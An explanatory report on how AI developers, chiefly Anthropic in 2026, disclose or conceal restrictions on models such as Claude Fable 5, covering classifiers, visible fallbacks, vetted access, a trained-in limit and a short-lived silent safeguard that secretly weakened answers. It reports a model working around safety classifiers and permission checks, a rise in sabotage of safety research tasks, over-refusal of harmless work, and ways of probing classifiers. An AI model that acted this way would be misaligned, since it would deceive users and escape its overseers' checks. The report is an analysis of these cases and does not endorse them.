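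The reviewers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers can't use. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't run the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down for all users in response to a US export control order. The reviewers found similar problems in the other companies' cards. They credited Anthropic with providing more information than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with competitors and about contamination, which is when a model has seen test answers during training. But they found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some contamination details it used to provide. They also criticized the silent safeguard.

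Their most serious charge was that the card makes the model look better than the evidence shows. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also got worse at handling conversations about self-harm and resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to Simula, Anthropic reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

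The card's summary partly supports this. Anthropic begins a passage on safeguards by saying that the new models "perform similarly to our previous models", and mentions the decline on suicide and self-harm two sentences later. A hurried reader could well stop at the first sentence. Still, the decline is in the summary at the front, where readers are more likely to see it than on page 150. The sevenfold rise is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because an event that was very rare before may still be rare.

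The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford and other universities, rates whole companies on 100 aspects of transparency, from how they build their models to how people use them (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may be due to changes in the companies and questions covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Those two shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

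These scores are a poor guide to the documents that Claude's users argued about in 2026. The Index assessed Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which have successors. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that OpenAI and Google submitted their own reports for scoring, while the Index team prepared Anthropic's. The Index also measures many things unrelated to a failed coding task, such as disclosure of environmental impact, so a company could score well overall and still hide a safeguard from its users.

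### A standard for reporting tests

In the documents that both reviews examined, each company decided what to report about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposed a common standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, so that readers have enough information to judge whether a test was rigorous. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing, and outsiders can use it to grade the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three reports that developers had published that spring, before the standard came out.

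The EU's Code already requires companies to give the AI Office some of this detail in private. They must report how they ran and scored each relevant test, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how its scores compare with people's. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. STREAM's main addition would be to put this kind of detail in public reports, where independent scientists could check it.

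The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it excludes the failures users complain about most. The same approach would work well for cases where a model falsely reports that it has finished its work. A checklist could require model cards to state the number of tasks, the failure rate, the previous model's result, and whether the usual instructions were in place. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would not have met the failure rate requirement.

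Better test reports alone would not reveal a deliberate limit, because a low score looks the same whether the developer suppressed the skill or failed to teach it to the model.

### Reasons for withholding detail

The usual arguments for withholding detail are misuse, trade secrets and cost. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, made the first two in a submission to the EU. It accepted that model cards help companies that build on a model, but opposed requiring the same level of disclosure to the general public. It argued that such a requirement would do nothing for accountability or trust, and could expose trade secrets and abilities with both harmful and beneficial uses.

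The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold some details. A full account of what triggers a weapons classifier would help people get around it, and the laws in California and New York sensibly allow companies to redact those details. The risk is a much weaker reason to hide that a safeguard exists. The notice that Fable 5's users get after a flagged biology question doesn't have to explain how the classifier works. It does give attackers some feedback, since they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing.

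As one compromise, several developers already share details privately with government institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. In a small example of what such readers can contribute, Simula's review drew attention to declines that Anthropic had published but not emphasized.

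Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold training methods, but they rarely justify withholding failure rates, because a competitor can buy access to a model and measure, for example, how often it invents the contents of a missing attachment. A deliberate reduction in ability is a harder case. Outsiders can measure the weakness but not the intention behind it, and disclosing that intention may reveal something about the company's strategy. However, the intention is also what a user who suspects sabotage most needs to know.

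IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. But IBM may have had more reason to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more transparent than those that also sell to consumers.

Cost matters most to small developers. The EU's Code lets them provide less detail, and California exempts developers below the revenue threshold from the summaries of catastrophic risk. For a large company, running the tests is expensive, but publishing another number from a finished test costs almost nothing. For example, OpenAI published only the ratio between the failure rates of Astra and its predecessor, but it must have already had both rates.

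## Choosing how to restrict a capability openly

A developer can openly restrict a risky skill in five ways. It can train the model to refuse, block requests with a classifier, pass flagged requests to a weaker model, reserve the skill for vetted customers, or limit the skill itself during training. Anthropic used all of these on Claude models in 2026, often several on the same model.

Each method also affects people who mean no harm, because attackers and defenders often want the same capabilities. A Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A hospital's security team could use such an attack to test its own computers, but a criminal could also use it against a hospital that hasn't installed the fix.

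### Refusal by the model

In post-training, a developer can reward the model for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, so the model learns a rough boundary between the two. The user gets a refusal in the model's own words and can explain why the request is legitimate. The main weakness of refusal is that attackers can make up explanations too.

It is hard to make a model more helpful with permitted requests without also making it laxer with prohibited ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards applied to customers' requests, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Anthropic found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects but handled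 single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

Users can mistake a refusal for inability, since "I can't help with that" could mean either. Partial refusals are more confusing. An agent might do nine parts of a job, skip the tenth because it looks harmful, and not mention this in its summary. To the user, the unexplained gap would look a lot like sabotage.

### A classifier that blocks

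A classifier runs separately from the model, so the developer can tighten or loosen it without retraining anything, and an attacker who persuades the model to comply still has to get past the classifier. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers set to block, the model made no progress, though nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

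Anthropic returns a reason when it blocks a request. If another company's app shows a generic error instead, the user will probably assume the service is down. Agents can also misread blocks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These workarounds and some other permission problems together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

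Classifiers also reduce customers' privacy somewhat. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. The company wants to use the data to spot attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. It promises to log every time a person looks at the data and not to train models on it.

### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

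Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if real targets are rare enough. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 300 are real targets. Its classifier catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Innocent requests | about 1,000 | about 998,700 | 999,700 |
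| All requests | about 1,270 | about 998,730 | 1,000,000 |

About 1,000 of the 1,270 flags are wrong. If each request comes from a different person, nearly four in five flagged users are innocent. A company can still truthfully advertise that the classifier flags only one in 1,000 innocent requests, while its support staff spend much of their time dealing with wrongly flagged users.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are real targets, *c* the share of targets that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent requests that it flags, then:

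share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, about 21% of flags are right. Catching every target would raise that share only to 23%, because the 1,000 wrong flags would remain. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 73%, with 270 right flags and 100 wrong ones.

One way to reduce wrong flags is to check twice. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 does this. The first check, which takes little compute, reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a request, and passes anything suspicious to a second check. Suppose a second check in the invented example cleared 90% of the wrong flags, but also 10% of the right ones. That would leave 100 wrong flags and 243 right ones. The service would now miss 57 real targets instead of 30. Whether the drop in wrong flags justifies the extra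 misses depends on how much damage one missed target could do.

Long sessions make false positives more noticeable. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged and the flags are independent, an agent that makes 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong flag. The flags usually won't be independent, because someone working on computer viruses all afternoon will trigger the classifier repeatedly, while an accountant never will.

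### Visible fallback in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it argued that passing a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8 and telling the user was a far better experience than a refusal. That seems right for most people, because Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model and many questions don't need anything stronger.

Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the other sessions. The company admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure doesn't show how often that happened, because it counts correct and mistaken flags together. It is also an average over all users, and biologists were affected much more than most.

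Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer sure that blocking the narrow set was enough. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

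Anthropic had drawn the category so broadly that a biologist with a harmless question often got the fallback, even when the classifier was working as designed. That could mean a substantially worse answer. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Axios reported that Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so customers had good reason to care which model answered.

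The notice makes a fallback easy to tell from an ordinary bad answer, if someone reads it. In a long agent run, Opus 4.8 might handle one flagged step, and later steps would build on its weaker work. A user who looks only at the finished product could then blame Fable 5 for the result. Users could also make the opposite mistake and blame a fallback for any poor answer. Checking for a notice would normally let them rule out a fallback, but this didn't work for AI development at launch because Anthropic used a silent safeguard there.

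Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer after launch, and they apparently did. By September, it reported fewer false positives on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 at launch. It also let all users ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. But Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more readily than Opus 5's, because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking and Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin.

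### Access for vetted users

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so deciding who gets which one means deciding which safeguards apply to them. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for cyberdefenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. It planned to give biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. A cancer researcher has no obvious need for help breaking into computers, so it makes sense to vet people for one field at a time.

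Everyone else has to apply for access. By November, organizations could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 through one program for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity. This disadvantages legitimate users who get approval slowly or not at all. Anthropic's first biology program was for a small number of researchers from life science organizations. A self-employed researcher or a small foreign lab would probably find it harder to prove good intentions than a large drug company.

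Vetting reduces false positives. Security professionals and biologists send many of the harmless requests that look dangerous, and those with vetted access no longer trigger the public classifier in their field. Anthropic also offers part of the benefit without vetting every user. Its Claude Security product, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. It is available to all customers on the Enterprise plan, who can use the model's skill for this defensive job but have no direct access to the model.

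Outsiders may see restricted access as marketing or favoritism, and they can't easily check because Anthropic chooses the partners. A more ordinary mistake is to read about a result from Mythos, try the same task on Fable, and conclude that Anthropic has secretly made the model worse. The two models do differ in cybersecurity and biology, but Anthropic discloses this.

### The trained-in limit in Claude Fable 5.2

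Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and disclosed the limit on chip code and language model design in its launch post. Later that month its spokesperson, Arbus, told a developer on X, in a reply that Pearl quotes, that "we limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work", and that the model was therefore "roughly as capable as Opus 5.5". The comparison presumably refers to the limited skills, since Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of Opus 5.5 in other areas. Arbus also said that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research at serving time.

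A kernel in this sense is a small program that carries out one of a model's basic calculations on an AI chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. A model repeats these calculations an enormous number of times, so faster kernels make the model cheaper to train and run. Someone who is good at writing kernels can train and run larger models, or more of them, on the same chips.

In September, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be as good as or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research and development, though still far from able to replace the company's own researchers. If kernels follow the general pattern, someone who upgrades from Fable 5.1 should therefore find Fable 5.2 about as useful for this work, but won't see the improvement that Fable 5.2 made in other areas.

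Arbus's description doesn't include the size of that missing improvement. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to compare Fable 5.2 with a version trained without the limit, or at least with a forecast based on earlier models. Arbus also gave no test scores showing how close "roughly" is, and "some AI research skills" could mean a few narrow tasks or quite a lot. The limit might also weaken related skills. Weather forecasters and physicists write kernels for the same kinds of chips, and a model that is mediocre at tuning code for AI may well be mediocre at tuning theirs.

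Software can't display a notice when a trained-in limit takes effect, because there is no event for it to detect, such as a classifier flagging a request. The same weights produce the mediocre kernel and all the model's other output, and the system contains no better answer to compare the kernel with. The model can't look up what its developer held back in training either, and can only repeat what its training text or instructions contain on the subject.

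Anthropic could show a general warning whenever someone asks for chip code. It would need a classifier to recognize those requests, and the warning would appear whether or not the limit had made that answer worse. This might still be worth doing, because otherwise users would have to read the launch post to know about the limit.

Without a warning, users can easily mistake the limit for a normal weakness, especially since Fable 5.2's performance is already uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that it barely improves on Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and improves greatly on others. Opus 5.5 stays ahead on two tests in which a judge grades the finished work, and Mowshowitz prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. An unimpressive result on kernels would therefore hardly seem unusual. Users who do know about the limit may make the opposite mistake and blame the limit for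 any bad answer about AI.

Mowshowitz also notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so a limit in the weights would apply to both. A vetted customer who gets Mythos 5.2 for biology would get the same mediocre kernels as everybody else.

### Comparing the five methods

| Method | What the user sees | Cost to innocent users | What it can look like | Can the developer lift it for one customer? |
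|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | A refusal in the model's own words | Lost answers and time spent explaining | Inability, or sabotage if an agent skips part of a job | Partly, through different instructions |
| Classifier that blocks | An error or a notice | No answer at all, plus some loss of privacy | An outage, if the app hides the reason | Yes |
| Visible fallback | A notice and an answer from a weaker model | A worse answer, plus some loss of privacy | A bad day for the stronger model, if nobody reads the notice | Yes |
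| Vetted access | An application form | Delay or exclusion | Favoritism, or a secretly weakened public model | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Trained-in limit | Nothing | Weaker work for everyone who needs the skill | A normal weakness, or sabotage | Only by training or keeping another version |

Visible fallback combined with vetted access looks like the best default for fields such as biology, where most users are harmless and many can prove it. Users still get an answer, know when it comes from a weaker model, and can apply for fuller access. A trained-in limit gives them none of that, but it needs no one to inspect requests, it never interrupts a job, and an attacker who gets past every safeguard still gets a model that is only mediocre at the restricted task.

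A trained-in limit also makes more sense when the request doesn't reveal who should get help. A classifier can often tell a question about vaccines from a plan to spread a disease. But a student and a rival AI company may ask for the same kernel, and a classifier that reads only the request can't tell them apart.

### Whether to restrict AI research at all

Almost everyone agrees that a developer should refuse some requests about weapons, but people disagree about which ones. There is no such agreement about refusing requests for help with AI research, which is legal, useful and a large part of what technical customers want from these models.

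The case for restricting AI research ability starts with its use in building the next model. If every developer can rent a model with this ability, careless developers speed up along with careful ones, and everyone has less time to find out whether each new model is safe. A model's safeguards also don't carry over to models built with its help. Anthropic warns that competitors could distill Fable 5, training their own models on its answers to copy its abilities, and then release those models without proper safeguards. A developer that used Fable 5 to invent better training methods could also end up with a capable model that lacks proper safeguards, though more slowly.

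This argument is strongest if the restricted model is well ahead of its rivals, and weaker if customers can switch to another model. According to Pearl, the developer Arbus replied to had already built a tool that sends Claude's work to other models, Astra or Neon. Anthropic also still sells Opus 5.5, so its limit withholds only what Fable 5.2 would have added. One company's limit can therefore delay a careless developer only a little, unless other leading companies adopt similar limits.

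Critics worry more about the company that sets the limit. Many of the Reddit users whose comments Pearl describes thought the limit was anticompetitive. Anthropic sells models to some of the people whose AI research it declines to help, so it profits if they fall behind, whatever its motives. According to Mowshowitz, the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If Anthropic's staff use models without the limit, the limit widens their lead over everyone outside the company. Arbus didn't say in the reply whether they do.

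That lead would matter even if Anthropic were the most careful developer. Outside researchers need good tools to check companies' safety claims. A small group with exclusive use of the best AI researchers would also gain power that no election or regulator gave it, and its customers would have to trust it to stay careful.

A broad ban on AI research would also hinder science, because much of modern science now involves building AI models. In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for over a week, assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, and designed and trained a machine-learning model to match cells that do the same job in different animals. The model beat one recently published in *Science* while being 100 times smaller. A broad ban would have blocked this project, even though the project threatens nobody.

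A narrow limit on kernels and language model design would probably not have affected it, which is the best argument for Anthropic's choice in November. These skills matter most to people who train large models, so limiting these skills harms biologists less than limiting machine learning in general. But a limit trained into the model leaves no room for exceptions. Anthropic can give a university lab access to restricted biology skills after checking its credentials, but it would have to maintain a second version of the model to do the same for an academic who studies kernels.

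Outsiders can check part of what Anthropic has disclosed. An evaluator such as METR could give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernels to speed up and publish both scores. If Fable 5.2 did much worse, the limit would be stricter than Arbus described. If the scores matched, the result would support his description, but only Anthropic could find out how much better the model would have been without the limit.

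## Restricting a model without telling the user: Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed on page 13 of the system card that the model would sometimes give deliberately weakened help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Unlike Fable 5's other new safeguards, this one came without a notice to the user. Anthropic announced a replacement for the safeguard less than two days later.

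### What the original card disclosed

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces the original section 1.5. Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Its examples of targeted work included pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare text and feed it to a model in training), software that spreads training over many chips, and chip design.

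Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker protections, though it said it was unsure how severe that risk was. Second, its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would hold back the companies most willing to ignore the ban. The essay points out that the ban in the consumer terms, read literally, could cover training almost any machine-learning model.

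The launch post, which far more people were likely to read, left this safeguard out. It listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as "the areas covered by the classifiers" and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". Axios's launch-day report gave the same list. The promise was true of those areas, but a customer who read only the post would reasonably have concluded that every restriction came with a notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the omission "quite misleading", which seems fair.

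### How the safeguard weakened an answer

Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activations as it runs to push its output toward or away from some trait. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers used alongside the model's weights, so the developer can change its behavior without retraining the whole model.

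Anthropic later described the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It weakened Claude's answers to flagged requests but left the underlying model as capable as before. Anthropic didn't disclose which method it used for which requests or how much worse the answers became. An engineer might have received a training script that ran a little slowly, or one that was close to useless. Anthropic's only reassurance in the card was that it expected little change in behavior beyond the reduced effectiveness, and that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

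In the card's section on model welfare, which considers whether Anthropic's models might have interests of their own, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, along with what looked like distress. The launched version didn't increase apparent distress compared with the unrestricted model. Anthropic also described the safeguard to Mythos 5 in interviews during development, and the model raised several concerns. Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before launch.

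### How many people it affected

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so a typical customer would probably never have encountered it.

The few affected organizations would have encountered the safeguard often. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the flagged requests, it would have acted on at least 30% of their requests (0.03% of all requests divided by 0.1% of organizations). AI developers probably use Claude more heavily than most customers, which would lower that share, but a team working on training infrastructure could still have received weakened answers many times a day.

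The estimate also doesn't show how many of those requests would have been innocent. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on Twitter confidently asserted that the true rate must be much higher than 0.03%. No one outside Anthropic had a good way to know.

### The case for keeping it silent

An attacker who can see which requests are refused can use that information to get around a safeguard, by sending many versions of a request, dropping the refused ones and building on the rest. Software can automate this, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method of this general kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer, the attacker has to evaluate every answer, which is slow and unreliable.

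Not telling users about a restriction can also give innocent users better answers. A classifier that attackers can probe has to cover many requests that resemble the risky ones, so it catches more harmless ones. Anthropic said that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and would produce very few false positives. Mowshowitz thought the policy was a serious mistake, but accepted that it was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the model's output.

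How well a hidden restriction works depends on who it is meant to stop. Anthropic clarified that it was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, according to Mowshowitz, and account bans do little to deter them. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that people who had never seen Fable 5's full ability at AI research might not recognize a weakened version. That could be true at first, but a large lab could test Fable 5 on problems the lab had already solved and compare the results with those from Claude Opus 4.8. An academic with a small budget would find this much harder, and so might well have taken longer to notice the restriction.

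The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, if they are harder to defeat. Part of the answer may be that silence saved time. Anthropic later said that visible safeguards take time to make robust, and that silent ones let it release Fable 5 quickly.

### The backlash

Criticism started on social media within hours of the release. Robert Scoble, a longtime technology blogger, had "never seen the AI community so angry at a major new model release", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

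Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though they were frustrating. He objected to the silent safeguard because it misled users, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did two days later.

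Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. Goldman reported that he also thought this "secret sabotage" supported the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. His objection carried some weight because he did not oppose unusual safeguards in general. After the reversal, he described Fable 5's other restrictions as crude but basically necessary, according to Mowshowitz.

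Other critics objected mainly to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked bitterly that the model would refuse to help with cancer research and become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

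Neyshabur's examples probably overstate the reach of the silent safeguard. Most questions about the biology of cancer would have triggered the visible fallback, and a small model for analyzing brain scans is very different from a frontier language model. But Anthropic hadn't published a precise boundary, and a researcher working near it could not tell whether the silent safeguard had applied to a request.

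### What silence did to users and testers

A user who gets a notice can complain about it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered the fallback, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. That false positive was absurd, but the writer could see it. Someone whose harmless training script had triggered the silent safeguard would have seen only a mediocre script and wouldn't have known there was an error to report. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic would have had less information for improving the classifier, and that the safeguard could have expanded without outsiders noticing.

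The safeguard could also harm people whose requests it never touched. A lot of safety research involves training language models or examining their internals, so it looks much like ordinary AI development. The essay describes friends in the field who were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Mowshowitz argued that openly downgrading 0.3% of requests would do less damage than silently weakening 0.03% if the silence made people worry about 3% of them. Those last figures are hypothetical, but the argument is good, because users act on their suspicions and can't check a rate that only the developer can measure.

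A hidden restriction would also have harmed independent testing, because evaluators need to know which model produced an answer. A visible fallback lets them find out, though it is inconvenient. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often because it classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. A separate log recorded each switch, so the evaluators could report results for the tasks Fable 5 had done alone as well as for the two models combined.

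Anthropic did something similar with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done through a command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, while Fable 5 scored 84.3% and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. The reported fallback rate gives readers a likely reason for the gap. If the safeguard had been silent, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was worse. This mistake would have been most likely on tests of AI research ability, since those tasks most resemble the work that Anthropic was restricting.

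Safety researchers, many of whom study how to detect sandbagging by a model, had a more specific complaint. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic had deliberately produced the same behavior in an aligned model, and raises the concern that users would learn to treat their agents as adversaries.

In the system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research inside other AI companies on its own initiative. It considers the risk manageable partly because those companies would be fairly likely to notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". But a company that knew about the silent safeguard could reasonably have blamed it for odd results, and might then have missed the rare case in which Claude really was working against the company.

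### The reversal

After criticism, Anthropic agreed late on Wednesday, June 10, to make the safeguards visible. It apologized and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff," in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, posted the details on X shortly before 11 p.m. in California. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week", and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal (ClaudeDevs, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

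The company accepted more false positives in return, at least until it improved the classifiers. Users could report mistakes from within Anthropic's products or through an appeal form.

One commenter on the essay soon gave an example. They had asked Fable 5 to check and fix possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and were switched to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. This person was probably an innocent user whom a narrower, silent safeguard would not have affected. The reversal therefore gave some users a weaker model, but they knew about it and could object.

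Anthropic published the revised system card on June 11. The new section 1.5 covers the same kinds of work and gives much the same reasons, but describes a classifier that triggers a fallback. It replaces the estimate of 0.03% of traffic with a prediction that the safeguard "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Anthropic kept the welfare findings about the old version and clearly labeled them. These findings provide most of the current card's information about how the original safeguard behaved.

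The change satisfied critics of the silence more than critics of the restriction itself. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic an A+ for reversing completely without first defending the mistake, but a B- for its explanation, because he thought the company could have taken more responsibility for how the error happened. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred that Anthropic drop this category of refusals. *Behold Mythos!* compared even the visible version to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing software. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Will Brown, of the AI startup Prime Intellect, felt Anthropic was telling the public it didn't trust anybody else to do AI research.

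### Whether "sabotage" was the right word

The critics were accusing Anthropic, not Claude, and they meant "sabotage" in its everyday sense, not the technical sense of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic clearly intended to weaken the answers, but it is less clear whether it intended to spoil anyone's work. The card describes limiting the model's effectiveness and doesn't mention planting errors. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wrote of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", which goes somewhat further than Anthropic's text. The distinction might not have helped users much in practice, because a team that builds on a second-rate design for a training system can lose weeks of work even if the design contains no deliberate mistakes.

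Disclosure counts in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic published the policy on the day of release, along with its reasons and an estimate of how many people would be affected, and critics knew about the safeguard only because of that disclosure. A company planning secret sabotage would be very unlikely to do this. But the disclosure would count for more if Anthropic hadn't promised notices in its launch post without mentioning the exception.

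The critics' strongest argument is that users couldn't see when the safeguard was active. Even someone who had read page 13 could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Users would naturally assume that an answer was the best Fable 5 could give, and the safeguard depended on that assumption. Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully" doesn't remove the problem, because a useful answer can still mislead the user about how good it is. Giving weaker help that looked complete was deceptive in a way that openly withholding help would not have been.

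Mowshowitz reasonably argues in defense of the silent safeguard that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output in ways users can't see, but most of those limits are fairly constant. The limit on chip code that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 in November also takes effect without a notice, but it applies to everyone, so a customer can test the model on that kind of work and expect similar results later. With the silent safeguard, a good answer to one request was poor evidence about the next, because a small change in wording might have triggered the classifier.

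"Sabotage" was therefore a fair description of what Anthropic did to a flagged answer, but "secret sabotage" is a less fair description of the policy, which was public. "Sabotage" also fits some cases better than others. A rival that was knowingly breaking the terms of service had little right to Fable 5's best work, but a researcher flagged by mistake had broken no rule, had paid extra for the model, and received deliberately weakened work without being told.

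### How OpenAI handled rerouting

OpenAI had already faced milder disputes over switching the model that answers a user. In a blog post on September 2, 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages, and many were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said on X that OpenAI was testing the system, which switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

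OpenAI had therefore disclosed the plan weeks before the complaints, but users could see the switch only by asking. OpenAI's purpose also differed from Anthropic's. It presented the other model as better suited to a person in distress, although people attached to GPT-4o often disagreed.

The second case, in February 2026, was more like Fable 5's visible fallback. OpenAI rerouted some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its new coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automated checks flagged possible cybersecurity misuse. OpenAI described this in its developer documentation and warned that legitimate security work might also trigger the switch. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message when a switch occurred. OpenAI promised to add the message to its other Codex products within days. Until then, some users could easily have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for work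 that GPT-5.2 had done.

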